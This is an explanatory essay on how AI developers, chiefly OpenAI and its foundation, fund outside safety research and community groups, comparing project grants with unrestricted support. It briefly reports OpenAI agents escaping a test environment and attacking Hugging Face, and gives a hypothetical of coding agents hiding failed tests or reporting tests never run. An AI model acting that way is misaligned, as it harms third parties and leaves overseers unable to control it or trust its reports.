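# How AI developers should fund outside safety research and work with affected communities

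## What developers pay for outside their own walls, and in what forms

AI developers, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time), employ their own safety staff and also support people outside the company. Some of these people are safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. They include academics, independent fellows, and staff at nonprofit laboratories and specialist evaluation firms. Others belong to affected communities, meaning people whose lives are changed by an AI system they neither built nor bought. A funder usually reaches these communities by paying a local organisation, such as a legal aid office or a newsroom, to take part in decisions about AI or to adapt to the technology.

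A developer can specify the work it pays for, let recipients choose it, or have someone else choose. It mattered little which option best served the public when funding was a few million dollars a year, but it matters more now that the foundation tied to OpenAI has promised a billion dollars.

### Why a developer would pay outsiders

Developers fund outside work partly because outsiders know things the company does not. A company's researchers share the same tools, deadlines and roughly the same view of which problems matter. A housing adviser in a small town probably knows better than any of them what goes wrong when a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August 2026, when it made grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it wanted independent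 organisations to test and challenge proposals it had published in April.

When a developer tests its own model and announces that it is safe, the public has little reason to believe the claim, however honest the test. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argues for independent institutions that evaluate model safety alongside the companies' own efforts. Zaremba runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of a larger job.

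Public trust and legal pressure are harder to separate, because any programme that follows a scandal can be seen as either voluntary or forced. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four evaluation organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) study its internal models and systems. Four months earlier its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure, because OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the company had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with acting voluntarily but complains that the access falls short of what its chief executive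 had promised in September.

The interests of funder and recipient can also diverge. A developer earns money when people use its models and loses some when a release is delayed. But a safety researcher's most useful finding may sometimes be a reason to delay a release, and a community may decide after a fair trial that it is better off without the product. Researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to soften the results of the first. This is one way sponsorship bias arises, the tendency of funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder.

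A developer can also pay for good work and then ignore it. When OpenAI announced a six-month Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* noted that fellows in such programmes typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI had given no details of how it would use their findings in its product decisions.

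### Grants, conditions and four choices

Most of this support comes as grants, which pay for work that mainly benefits someone other than the funder, whereas a contract buys a service for the payer's own use. Agreements with evaluators have features of both. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reports, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, with a budget and usually a deliverable such as a paper or dataset. Funders often find projects by publishing a request for proposals, which lists the problems they will pay people to study. An unrestricted grant lets the recipient spend the money on any part of its mission, including rent and salaries.

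A grant can be unrestricted without being unconditional. Restrictions limit what the money may buy, while conditions set out what has to happen for the recipient to get or keep the money, such as delivering a set output or passing a milestone.

Funding arrangements differ in how much the funder decides what gets studied. OpenAI's fellowship names priority areas, including the oversight of AI agents and misuse that could do severe harm, and fellows work within these broad areas. This gives them more freedom than a call for one particular benchmark, but much less than unrestricted support, where the recipient sets its own agenda.

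A developer that funds outside work need not choose the recipients itself. Its staff can review the applications, or it can give the money to an intermediary that chooses or manages the final recipients, as contributors do with the AI Safety Fund and with the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. It can also use participatory grantmaking, which gives people affected by a fund's work a binding say over who receives the money. A funder that only consults people keeps the decision, as OpenAI's nonprofit did with the advisory board it convened in 2025. The board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, urged extensive consultation with communities, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* describes its guidance as nonbinding.

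Developers can also give support in kind, including computing time, credits for an API (the interface that other software uses to call a model), access to models, and mentoring. Anthropic's fellows get funding, mentoring and computing. In October 2026 the company also committed $5 million in cash, computing and access to its Claude models to help mathematicians cope with AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The Simons Foundation, a science funder, will manage and award the support. Such a mixture is hard to value. Researchers cannot pay their rent with credits, and supplying credits probably costs a developer less than the list price. But a researcher who needs to examine an unreleased model cannot buy that access anywhere else.

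Finally, developers choose what to ask of recipients in return. OpenAI expects its fellows to produce papers, benchmarks or datasets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams funded by OpenAI's $2 million commitment to research on AI and children keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

Apollo Research's terms for its four months inside OpenAI, which thezvi reproduces, are more complicated. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms let Apollo keep its conclusions but give OpenAI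 some control over the evidence readers would need to check them.

### One grant of $200,000, written two ways

Imagine a nonprofit laboratory with six staff that studies AI agents that write software, and a developer that wants to give it $200,000.

| | As a project grant | As unrestricted support |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | The developer, in a request for proposals; the laboratory proposes a method | The laboratory |
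| Who picks the recipient | The developer, from applications on that problem | The developer, on the laboratory's record and mission |
| What the developer gives | $100,000 at the start, $100,000 on accepting an interim report | $200,000 at the start |
| What the laboratory owes | A dataset and a paper within twelve months | A letter at the end of the year |

In the project version, the developer wants a way to detect agents that hide failed tests from the programmer. The budget allots $130,000 to one researcher, $35,000 to computing and $15,000 to human testers. The remaining $20,000, about 11% of the $180,000 in direct costs, goes to indirect costs such as rent, accounting and management, which no single project causes. If the laboratory's actual indirect costs are 25% of direct costs, it needs $45,000 and must find the missing $25,000 elsewhere.

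Suppose that in the third month the researcher notices that the agents rarely hide failed tests but often report results for tests they never ran. The false reports look like the better thing to study, but the laboratory has to ask the developer's permission to pursue them.

With unrestricted support, the laboratory can simply change course, and it might never have started on hidden test failures. It could pay half an accountant's salary, put $60,000 into reserve and spend the rest on a problem that the developer had not thought of or would rather nobody examined. It could also waste the money, and the developer might not learn this from the year-end letter.

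Small changes to the terms would produce the mixed cases. The developer could let the laboratory spend the money however it likes, but withhold $100,000 until the laboratory appoints two new board members, which makes the support unrestricted but conditional. Or it could pay the whole project grant on the first day and ask for nothing back if the study fails. That grant would be unconditional but still restricted, because the laboratory would have to spend all of it on studying hidden test failures.

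### Company money and foundation money

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation are separate legal bodies that both make grants, although headlines often call both "OpenAI". The company, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. The foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company and, according to Observer (2026), took a 26% stake in it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company provides the policy grants, the child-safety money and the Safety Fellowship. The People-First AI Fund, which makes unrestricted grants to American community organisations, belongs to the foundation.

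A company may legitimately pay for outside work partly to gain good publicity or a better product. But a charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can act if it does not. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI's restructuring for about a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) claims that his office secured concessions that ensure charitable assets go to their intended purpose.

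Although the foundation has a separate duty, its financial interest is still tied to the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its holding in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Outside donations do almost nothing to reduce that dependence, since the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. Research that damaged the company's value would therefore shrink the foundation's future budget. The people overlap too. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Zaremba left the company's research side in March 2026 to run the resilience programme, as Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out* reports.

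California has since sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that they knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the court decides, a foundation that is a defendant in an AI safety case is in an awkward position as a funder of AI safety research.

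### How much money, and how much of it for safety

Press reports tend to mix up the amounts that developers pledge, approve and actually pay. None of these amounts shows what would have happened without the grant. If another funder was about to pay for the same study, the developer's money added little.

OpenAI's nonprofit has the clearest record because American charities file public tax returns. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it granted about $7.6 million. About a quarter of that went to two safety grants that Observer identified: $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the control of AI systems more capable than people.

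The OpenAI Foundation's grants rose to about $41 million in 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to community organisations that December. If both figures are right, the foundation gave almost nothing to outside safety researchers in 2025.

The large sums are pledges. In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no time frame. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion. Observer gives the period as "this year", but Zaremba writes "over the next year", which would run into 2027. A billion dollars is about 130 times the 2024 total and 0.6% of the foundation's holding in OpenAI.

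TMTPost, a Chinese business outlet, reported in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The figure calls for some caution because TMTPost relays another outlet's report and attributes the number to the foundation's latest tax filing, which covers 2025 and is unlikely to include payments made in 2026. It seems more likely that the number came from a statement by the foundation.

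Several of the foundation's 2026 announcements carry sums, and they lean towards health:

- $100 million for a first round of life sciences grants, which Zaremba mentions
- more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe
- more than $130 million for AI resilience, which the foundation was still finalising when Zaremba wrote
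- $50 million for the second People-First round, from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

These come to roughly $405 million, more than half of it for health. The $130 million for resilience covers four areas (biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people), so model safety research gets only part of it. If the money were split evenly, which is a guess, model safety would get about $33 million, still about seventeen times the combined value of the two safety grants of 2024.

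OpenAI's own grants are small compared with its cash burn. It put $5 million into the Simons Foundation's mathematics programme, which is not safety work, and $2 million into research on children. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash that year.

Comparable totals for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are scarce. Companies don't have to itemise their gifts publicly as charities do, and their spending on stipends, computing and staff time is hidden within research budgets. Campus Technology lists fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships at all four companies but gives no amounts. Anthropic's $5 million for mathematicians is public, but like OpenAI's, it is not a safety grant.

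The best figure for joint funding comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which puts the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023, at over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Meta is not listed as a contributor. Even if the four companies had supplied all of a $10 million fund, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each.

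## The case for unrestricted support

One argument for unrestricted grants is that grantees know about needs their funders can't see. The director of a legal aid office knows which clients she turned away this week, while a programme officer at a foundation may read about them in a report next spring. If they agree on a detailed budget in January, the money goes to the needs they could foresee then. An unrestricted grant lets the director redirect the money in June if needs have changed.

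### The argument as its supporters make it

The trust-based philanthropy movement has argued hardest for unrestricted support. Its main campaign began in 2020, when a small group of funders began promoting six grantmaking practices, as one organiser recounts in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *6 Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking* lists multi-year, unrestricted funding first, on the ground that nonprofits' work is "long term and unpredictable". The project also wants funders to take on more of the work of finding and vetting grantees, cut paperwork, act on what communities tell them, and offer help besides money.

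Paperwork for project grants can take up much of a charity's staff time. In an invented example, a charity has ten project grants of $100,000, and each requires 80 hours of staff time a year for applications, separate accounts and reports. That adds up to 800 hours, roughly two-fifths of a full-time job. A single unrestricted grant of $1 million, with one letter due at the end, would free most of that time. The paperwork grows with the number of funders, and no individual funder sees the total.

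Supporters also make a claim about power. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project argues that "philanthropy has a power problem" because foundations get in the way of work that nonprofits understand better. The claim about information and paperwork is empirical, so a funder could change its mind after seeing evidence on whether unrestricted grants get better results. But someone who thinks foundations hold power they never earned might want unrestricted grants even if the results were slightly worse.

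Leaders of the trust-based philanthropy movement say on the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Trust-Based Blog* that "money with no strings attached" oversimplifies their approach, and that funders and grantees should still hold each other to account and evaluate the work. Pia Infante, a senior fellow at the project, thanked the billionaire donor MacKenzie Scott for her "trust-based" giving. Infante later decided that she had used the label too hastily, because Scott made large unrestricted gifts but went about it differently. On this view, a developer that gives unrestricted money and then has no further contact with the grantee has adopted only part of the approach.

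Some funders fear that giving without donor direction is riskier and less strategic, and that it could overwhelm recipients, according to Bridgespan's *The Trust-Based Philanthropy Conundrum*. Even committed funders find it hard to adopt fully. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy* reports that more than two-thirds of the project's own members had introduced or increased general operating support, but only about a third gave most of their funding as multi-year, unrestricted grants. Infante told the Chronicle that the big challenge was to demonstrate that such grants have positive effects. The argument for them is plausible but still needs that evidence. Many nonprofits endorse it, but they would prefer fewer restrictions whether or not the public benefited. Trials of cash transfers to poor households test a similar idea more rigorously, though with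 very different recipients.

### What the Nonprofit Commission asked for

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025), which the nonprofit convened that year, brought these ideas to AI. Over three months, it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, including unions, businesses, churches, schools and civil rights groups. It described these organisations as representing over 7 million Americans, though this figure measures their reach rather than the number of people consulted.

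The Commission wanted multi-year "anchor" funding for grassroots and civic institutions working on issues such as housing, education and employment. It also wanted regional hubs of community foundations and other trusted local bodies to help design funding priorities. One listening session in Southern California went further and asked OpenAI to help communities govern how resources are distributed. Unrestricted grants do not do this, because they let an organisation decide how to spend its own grant but give it no say over who gets the next one.

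The Commission's most useful argument is against what it called "appeasement logic", in which grantees learn to copy a funder's language and metrics to get money. The Commission thought this stifled innovation. It probably also misleads the funder. If every applicant describes its problems in the funder's terms, the funder's priorities will keep seeming to match what communities need, even when they don't. So a foundation that is fairly confident in its judgement still has a reason to loosen its conditions, because it might otherwise never hear that it is wrong.

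The Commission's report is good evidence that community leaders make these arguments, but weak evidence about whether the arguments are correct. OpenAI set up the Commission, although its members wrote that they initiated every engagement themselves and on their own terms. They also acknowledged that some communities distrusted the process, given long histories of extractive research and symbolic inclusion. The report presents what members heard as themes and quotations, so a reader cannot tell whether 50 or 450 of the participants cared about multi-year funding.

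OpenAI's board thanked the Commission, called the contributions valuable input and promised to keep listening. The board did not commit to any particular recommendation in its statement. But in the same month, OpenAI responded to the Commission's advice by promising nonprofits $50 million, which became the People-First AI Fund.

### How the People-First AI Fund works

The fund is the largest test so far of unrestricted giving by an organization tied to an AI developer. It has made three quite different sets of grants.

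| | 2025 open call | 2025 second set | 2026 open call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $40.5 million | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 6 | 163 |
| Average grant | about $195,000 | about $1.6 million | about $307,000 |
| Topics | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity | Health, local journalism | Support services, arts and culture, journalism |
| Spending terms | Unrestricted | Mostly described by purpose | Unrestricted, except for regranting bodies |

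OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) set a one-month application window for the first call and explained the unrestricted terms as a commitment to support nonprofits' expertise. About 3,000 organisations applied, and roughly 7% succeeded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions.

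The Associated Press (2025) reported that the second set of grants, unlike the first, would be based on the board's recommendations. Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, quotes the foundation's description of them as "Board-directed grants". The foundation has named the six recipients and explained why their fields matter, but it has not described a competition for the money or said which other organisations the board considered.

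These six grants also look more like project funding. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that Every Cure, which searches for new uses for approved drugs, would use its grant to expand its AI platform. It also wrote that the Lenfest Institute for Journalism would work with Axios Media and other partners to train local reporters. Another grant went to the Manton Center, a research centre inside Boston Children's Hospital, although the rules of the open call barred centres inside larger institutions from applying. There may be good reasons for the exception, since the centre works on diagnosing rare diseases, but it shows that the board followed different rules from the ones it set for the public.

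In *Committing to communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to give each organisation in the 2026 open call up to 10% of that organisation's annual budget. A charity with a budget of $500,000 could therefore receive at most $50,000, and one with a budget of $10 million could receive $1 million. If the foundation kept to that ceiling, an average grant of $307,000 implies that the average recipient had a budget of at least $3.07 million. Most of the money therefore probably went to established organisations with paid staff rather than small volunteer groups.

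Applicants answered five questions in at most 1,450 words total and supplied financial documents. The foundation may ask grantees for brief updates or "light-touch check-ins", but it mentions no deliverables or milestones, so the grants are nearly unconditional as well as unrestricted.

The fund does much of what the trust-based movement wants on paperwork, but not on duration. The OpenAI Foundation makes one-time awards and tells recipients not to expect renewal, because it wants to reach new organisations. Only a small number of the 2026 grantees had received money before. This spreads the money more widely, but a careful director will hesitate to use a grant that ends to hire permanent staff. She is more likely to buy equipment, pay a consultant or add to reserves. The Commission made the case for anchor funding for organisations that build trust over years, and a single payment worth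 a tenth of one year's budget is a weak form of that support.

An open call also puts the work of finding a match back on applicants. If each of the 3,000 organisations that applied in 2025 spent 20 hours on its application, which is a guess, the total was 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. More than nine-tenths of that time went into applications that won no grant. The trust-based alternative, in which foundation staff seek out promising grantees, would save most of those hours, but it would favour organisations that the staff already knew or could easily find. Avoiding that bias seems to justify the extra work of an open call, particularly if the form is short.

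### What the foundation still decides

Unrestricted terms apply only after the foundation has chosen a recipient, and it has most of its influence before then, when it chooses the topics. It moved from AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity in 2025 to support services, arts and journalism in 2026, citing lessons from the first round and community feedback. A job-training charity that fitted the first call well would have had a harder time with the second, whatever its community needed that year.

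The funder also decides who may apply. The OpenAI Foundation limited the 2026 call to American public charities, mostly with budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, and expected to favour those between $1 million and $8 million. It excluded academic research centres, university-affiliated institutes, think tanks and fiscally sponsored programmes, which operate under another charity's legal status because they have none of their own. Many new community groups start this way. Some of these limits are easy to defend, since a foundation with a small staff cannot investigate thousands of tiny groups, and a university has other sources of money. But the case for unrestricted support rests on the idea that those closest to a problem know most about it, and some of the closest groups are too small or too new to qualify.

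Regranting bodies, such as community foundations, pass money on to smaller groups. The fund's 2025 rules excluded any organisation that would use its grant this way. In 2026 the foundation admitted some of them, recognising that they reach grassroots efforts that struggle to get money from large funders, but it denied them unrestricted operating grants. They face separate terms on the use of funds, checks and reporting, and the grants they make must match the fund's focus areas. A funder has an obvious reason for caution, because misuse is harder to spot when money passes through more organisations. Still, the fund gives the regional bodies that the Commission wanted to help set priorities less freedom than it gives a theatre or a newsroom.

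The fund also requires applicants to be interested in AI, though not in OpenAI's products. The OpenAI Foundation describes the fund as "product-agnostic", and grantees may use any company's tools or none. The foundation gives them no free OpenAI accounts or credits, and it promises that their choice of tools will not affect its decisions. These rules guard against the fund becoming a sales channel for OpenAI. But applicants must show a genuine interest in how AI could strengthen their work, and one of the five questions asks what they are doing or want to do with it. A tenants' group that had looked at chatbots and decided against using them would find that question awkward.

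The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh, one of the first grantees, received $90,000, or 10% of its annual budget. Its executive director, Lindsey Nova, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the orchestra already used ChatGPT for drafting and had mentioned this in its application. It proposed to look into developing two apps, one of which would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the relevant clips. Nova seems sincerely interested in the idea, but the foundation had asked for proposals about AI, so we can't tell whether the orchestra would otherwise have put an app ahead of instruments or teachers. This is the distortion the Commission warned about. The unrestricted terms soften it, because the orchestra can drop the app and spend the money on instruments if the idea turns out to be poor.

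The foundation keeps more control over some of its other giving. In May 2026 it committed $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI, five times the size of that year's People-First round. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* reports that the foundation plans to run some of those programmes directly. So far, the foundation has given its least restricted funding in fairly small amounts.

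### How much of this is safety work

Very little of it, on any narrow definition. The Commission had asked the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it. It suggested "red-teaming hubs" where civil society groups would do such testing alongside technology ethicists, unions and human rights organisations. None of the three focus areas in 2026 covers this, and the grantees that the foundation chose to highlight are mostly putting AI to use:

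- Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance is piloting AI tools for client intake and for material in several languages.
- JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction.
- The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans a searchable concert archive and an AI listening companion for newcomers to jazz.
- Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom, uses AI to make the state legislature's records easier to search.

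These are sensible things for a charity to try, and some may prevent harm. Renters and legal aid partners are shaping JustFix's tools, so they may catch bad advice before a tenant relies on it. Local reporters who understand AI are better able to notice when a public agency uses it badly. If safety includes helping people live with a new technology, part of the fund counts as safety spending. But the fund doesn't pay for research into how AI systems fail, so the $50 million doesn't belong in a total for AI safety.

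The fund left safety out without abandoning the Commission's advice, since safety was one of ten strategic priorities in the Commission's report, which also called for money for the arts, essential services and local storytelling. The foundation also has a separate AI resilience programme, and it could reasonably reply that safety research belongs there. The gap is in safety testing done partly by the people affected by AI, which the Commission proposed. For example, a tenants' organisation could put a few hundred eviction questions to the leading chatbots, in English and Spanish, and have housing lawyers mark the answers. A People-First grantee is free to spend its money on this, but it would have to think of the idea, find technical help and persuade a developer to act on the results, with no particular help from the fund.

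The exclusions also matter here because many people who study AI safety work at universities or think tanks, which cannot apply. Yet the case for unrestricted support applies to them at least as well as to an orchestra. The six-person laboratory described earlier needed permission to pursue a better question it found in the third month of its project. The argument about information and paperwork doesn't justify letting a dance company change course without permission while denying a safety laboratory the same freedom. So far, the foundation has used unrestricted money most boldly with organisations that are unlikely to publish anything damaging about OpenAI's models.

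### Whether the gifts buy goodwill

The most common suspicion about corporate generosity is that it serves the company's reputation. People told the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit that conventional philanthropy had sometimes become a system of "reputation management". They were talking about philanthropy in general, but the charge fits OpenAI closely. The company convened the Commission while California's attorney general was investigating its restructuring, and the foundation announced its first grants about five weeks after the two sides reached an agreement. Its 2026 grantees are spread over 35 states and Washington, D.C., and many are organisations that local politicians like to be publicly associated with. The first grants were also cheap for the foundation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) compared them with its equity of roughly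 $130 billion, and they made up about 0.03% of that.

Unrestricted grants might even be better than project grants for this purpose. A study can produce results its funder doesn't want, while supporting a much-loved library mostly earns the funder thanks. Even if no one asks for anything in return, a library director who is grateful or hopes for another grant may decide not to sign an open letter about AI companies.

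Several of the fund's rules counter this charge, whether or not the foundation intended them to. Grantees are free to choose their own tools, and the published terms do not require them to give the foundation publicity. Because the awards are one-off, a grantee has less to lose by speaking out than it would if a renewal were due next year. This protection is only partial, since past grantees may apply again and may also qualify for the foundation's other programmes. The movement wants multi-year funding because it makes organisations secure, but a long relationship could make a recipient more dependent when the donor is tied to a company the recipient might need to criticise. A multi-year grant that was guaranteed at the start and could not be withdrawn over a public disagreement would avoid most of this problem, but the fund has not offered one.

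The early reactions of grantees are weak evidence. Nova told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the award was a shock, and argued that since AI will not go away, people should try to put it to good use. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who helped with the application and whose wife sits on the orchestra's board, praised the simple process and the unrestricted terms, and was surprised that more nonprofits had not applied. Both spoke in the week of the announcement, about money their side had just won.

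A more informative test would be whether grantees who later criticise OpenAI do worse in future rounds, or whether grantees criticise it less often than similar organisations that narrowly missed out on funding. The foundation has the list of unsuccessful applicants needed for that second comparison. The Commission had asked for something similar, with clear selection criteria, a public dashboard of grants and an independently written report card after a year.

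## The case for projects designed by the funder

A funder can only give unrestricted support to people who are already doing something worth supporting. If nobody is working on a problem, a funder can design a project itself by describing the work, offering money and seeing who comes forward.

### Why a developer might pick the problem itself

A developer studies a model for months before the public can use it, and it keeps records that outsiders never see, such as training logs and alerts about agents that behaved oddly. OpenAI argues that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing. Outsiders can hardly study some questions without a developer's help. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will test claims inside OpenAI, including that the company's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions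 during internal use. Even with a generous unrestricted grant, an outside laboratory might be unable to study this, because OpenAI holds the records.

But a developer that knows about a failure can publish it and let anyone decide whether to work on it. Knowing early is a reason for the developer to design the project only when it can't share what it knows, perhaps because the details would help criminals or because the evidence is in confidential training data. The developer is also the first to know which failures would embarrass it, and it could leave those out of its call for proposals.

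I think the best argument funders have is that some useful work attracts nobody until someone offers to pay for it. This would apply even to a funder with no secrets.

Mahajan and Trefethen make this case for the OpenAI Foundation's health programme, arguing that some datasets of enormous public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. Safety research has the same problem with measurement tools. A team that spends a year building a standard test helps its rivals, who can use the test to publish more exciting papers. OpenAI's $2 million for research on children is meant for this kind of work and, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, pays for shared tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for young people.

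A funder that names a problem can also bring in people who have never worked on it. A specialist in software testing may not know that her skills would help catch deceptive AI agents. Unrestricted support is unlikely to reach her because she has no record in AI safety for a funder to judge, but she might answer a call that describes the problem clearly.

Funders also have to account for how they spend their money. A charity must be able to show that its grants served its charitable purpose, and a government agency answers to auditors and legislators. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP that tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. Project reports could provide some of that information if the funder published them.

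Still, accountability doesn't always require a project grant. An American charity must spend all its money on charitable purposes, so a foundation can give it unrestricted support and still meet its own duty. A written project matters more when the recipient is an individual or a business, because they could otherwise spend the money on anything. The accountability argument hardly applies to grants that OpenAI makes from company funds, which are not charitable money.

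### From the call to the final report

A $200,000 project grant to the six-person laboratory that studies coding agents would take several steps. The developer's staff first write a call for proposals, describing the problem, the sums on offer and who may apply. The call can be a paragraph or much longer. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, published a separate page on what it wanted from proposals in each of 21 research areas, with eligibility criteria and suggested projects.

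The laboratory then writes a proposal. Some funders ask for a short one first to save applicants' time. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. Applicants who passed that stage then sent a research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, a short video call would usually settle the remaining questions, while larger requests needed more discussion. The whole process was supposed to take about two months.

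If the reviewers approve the project, the developer and the laboratory sign an agreement that sets the budget and payment dates. The agreement should also settle who owns the results, whether the laboratory may publish them without permission, and how the laboratory can change the plan. The developer's staff read the interim report before paying the second half of the funding, and at the end they check the dataset and paper against the agreement.

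The main financial advantage of project grants comes from the interim decision. Suppose a funder has $2 million for projects that cost $200,000 each, and half of all projects turn out to be worthless. It could fund ten projects in full, or pay half of each grant at the start and stop the projects that look bad at the midpoint. The table assumes that reviewers catch every worthless project, that their time costs nothing, and that a project stopped halfway produces nothing useful.

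| How the funder pays | Projects started | Good projects finished |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 10 | 5 |
| In halves, with no good project stopped by mistake | about 13 | about 6.7 |
| In halves, with a third of good projects stopped by mistake | 15 | 5 |
| In halves, with half of good projects stopped by mistake | 16 | 4 |

With perfect reviewers, the funder gets a third more good research for its money. This gain disappears once reviewers mistakenly stop a third of the good projects, and these assumptions are favourable to the reviewers. Such mistakes seem quite likely in exploratory research. For example, a reviewer who learned at the midpoint that agents rarely hide failed tests could conclude that the project had failed, even though the finding had led the laboratory to a better question. The power to stop a project is more useful when progress is easy to see, such as when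 a team has promised 10,000 labelled examples and collected 300.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, when it had a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. At the time, developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. *Superalignment Fast Grants* explained that this might stop working with superhuman models, because if one wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether it was safe to run.

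The company named three research directions that particularly interested it:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation, which asks how a powerful model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it, as people would have to do with superhuman AI.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might one day make an AI lie detector possible.
- Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

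OpenAI also welcomed work on other topics, such as honesty and resistance to deliberate attacks. Its programme therefore gave researchers less freedom than an unrestricted fund would, but much more than a contract for one particular benchmark.

OpenAI funded the $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

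OpenAI asked grantees for only a brief email each quarter and required them to make their results public at the end. It promised a Slack workspace where they could talk to its researchers, and it also planned office hours. So a funder can choose the problems without demanding much paperwork, which weakens one of the trust-based movement's main complaints about project grants.

Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to Granted, a directory of funding opportunities, and OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%. If the average grant was $200,000, which is a guess, $10 million would have paid for 50 grants, and that acceptance rate would mean more than 2,500 applications.

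Oxford's award funded a project based on the research agenda of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student. He and his colleagues planned to use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. OpenAI had named the broad area, but the specific ideas were Venhoff's. The superalignment grant from OpenAI's nonprofit to Berkeley was probably part of the same programme, since the year, subject and size all fit.

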